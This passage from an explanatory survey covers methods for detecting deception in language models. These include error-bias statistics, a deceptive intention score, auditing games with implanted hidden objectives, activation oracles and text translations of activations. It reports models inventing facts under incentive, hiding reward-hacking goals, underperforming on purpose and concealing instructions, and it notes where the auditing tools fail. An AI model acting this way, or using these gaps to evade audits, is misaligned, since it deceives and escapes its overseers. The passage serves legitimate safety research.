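But the same pattern would appear if the chatbot had been lying, had learned the developer's advertising claims as true, or had learned to praise a brand name automatically. The expected number also needs justification. If the training data covered the rival's products badly, 65 of the 100 errors might favour the developer without any special bias, and z would be only about 1. One control is to swap the product names in the prompts and see whether the errors follow the names. The method also needs many errors. If 70% of them favour the developer, 25 errors are enough to reach z = 2, but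 if 55% do, it takes 400, and someone has to establish the truth in every case.

Wu and colleagues apply a similar idea to their contact puzzles. Their Deceptive Intention Score compares how often a model is right when the chain is complete (L) and when a link is missing (B). L′ and B′ are the same puzzles with the opposite question, whether one person *cannot* contact another:

ρ = ½ · ln( [P(Yes | L) / P(No | B)] × [P(No | L′) / P(Yes | B′)] )

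Each term is the probability of a correct answer. Suppose a model is biased toward answering "Yes", so it is right 90% of the time when "Yes" is correct and 60% of the time when "No" is. The two ratios, 1.5 and 0.67, then cancel, and ρ is 0. If the model is instead right on 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones, however the question is worded, both ratios are 1.5 and ρ is 0.41. A positive ρ means the model tends to invent contacts, and a negative ρ means it tends to deny real ones.

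They tested 16 models on 1,000 puzzles of each type and length. Of the four models they describe most closely, o3-mini was biased toward denying contacts at every length, and the other three toward inventing them. The bias became stronger as the puzzles grew longer. It also responded to an incentive, with GPT-4o and a small Gemma model inventing more contacts when they added to the prompt that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed.

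Wu and colleagues recognise that a high score doesn't show that the model knows its answer is false, so it could come from a systematic hallucination. They consider high scores on both of their measures strong evidence of deception, and the two scores do rise together across models, with a rank correlation above 0.69. This seems too generous, because a model might treat a list of mostly connected people in a long puzzle as fully connected. It would then invent contacts on long chains but answer the short follow-up correctly, raising both scores without trying to mislead anyone. It is also unclear who would benefit from an invented contact between Lucy Young and Alice White.

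### Looking for the goal

An auditor can also search for a goal that would explain a model's behaviour, without judging whether any particular statement is a lie. Samuel Marks and other researchers introduced the auditing game in 2025 to test this approach. Researchers finetune a model to have knowledge or behaviour that it won't reveal under ordinary questioning, then measure how well a tool helps to uncover it (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of four human teams in the original game discovered their model's hidden objective of reward hacking. It also describes another game in which access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

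Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the original game's model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, in more detail. The model put chocolate in every recipe, asked users for tips and broke coding conventions, and a single hidden motivation explained dozens of such habits. The model might represent chocolate as an improvement to a stew. A lie detector would then not flag the recipe, but an auditor who had found the motivation would know not to trust the recipe.

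Earlier tools had helped auditors win mainly by leading them to the training data that caused the behaviour. In practice, such data may be very rare, or no particular data may be responsible. Anthropic therefore withheld the data and gave an AI auditor the tool that translates activations into text. The auditor found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools. This is progress on a hard version of the game, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't establish that a model has no such motivation.

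Auditors can also use activation oracles, which caught most of the false denials about a user's gender. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds of task:

- answering questions about the system prompt behind a conversation
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- predicting the words that came just before or after the activations

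None of the training activations came from a finetuned model, but the oracles still worked to some extent on models with secrets. On models that give hints about a word they never write, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that follow coded instructions and conceal them, an oracle succeeded 59% of the time, against 52% for the best such method. An oracle could also identify the subject of harmful training from the difference between a model's activations before and after finetuning, about as well as the method of Minder and colleagues.

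These tools can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. An oracle that correctly reports a user's gender may have inferred it from the user's words, and the model it examined may never have made that inference. Karvonen and colleagues tested prompts that contained only a fictional person's name, so that the text did not reveal the answer. Oracles for open models recovered the facts that finetuning had taught about that person only about 14% of the time.

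Text translations have a similar problem, since they sometimes describe phrases that aren't in the conversation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a tool which started from implausible descriptions reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recur over several tokens were more often true. But they showed this only for claims about the text, which they could check, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model's goals.

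One partial check is to change something that should affect the model's internal state and see whether the translations change too. The same researchers did this for suspicion of being tested. The translations suggested suspicion on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations, and they suggested it less often when the researchers made test scenarios more realistic. A similar check for goals would need models whose goals the researchers already know, and these usually come from narrow finetuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on such models can vary a lot with training details, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that nobody implanted.

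Looking for goals also fails when the model doesn't represent one. A reflex can mislead people without the model representing any aim, and a plan can have a harmful effect even if each step is harmless. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team is nevertheless prioritising this kind of work because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and because investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. The team already uses tools that translate activations into text for monitoring, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

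### Matching the method to the case

The table assumes that a statement is false and misleading, and gives the most that each method could contribute.

| Method | False belief from training | Belief changed by context or role | Model persuaded itself while reasoning | Reflex | No settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check outside evidence | Exposes the error if someone can judge the claim | Same | Same | Same | Same |
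| Ask again elsewhere | Fails, because the answer stays false | Works if the new context removes the influence | Works if the incentive was in the prompt | Works if the cue is gone | Shows inconsistency, but not which answer to trust |
| Compare with an earlier version | Works best after narrow training | Fails, because the weights are the same | Helps only if training created the habit | May reveal the training behind it | Little help |
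| Look for the cause | Leads back to training data at best | Works if the influence is in the context | Works for incentives that investigators can vary | May identify the cue | May show what tipped the answer |
| Test which way errors lean | Detects a bias across many claims | Detects a bias across many conversations | Detects a bias across many answers | Only if the reflexes favour one side | Only if the answers lean one way |
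| Look for a goal | Helps if a goal accompanies the belief | Helps if the goal is active in that role | Helps if the model represents the goal | Fails if there is no goal | Helps if the goal is more stable than the answers |
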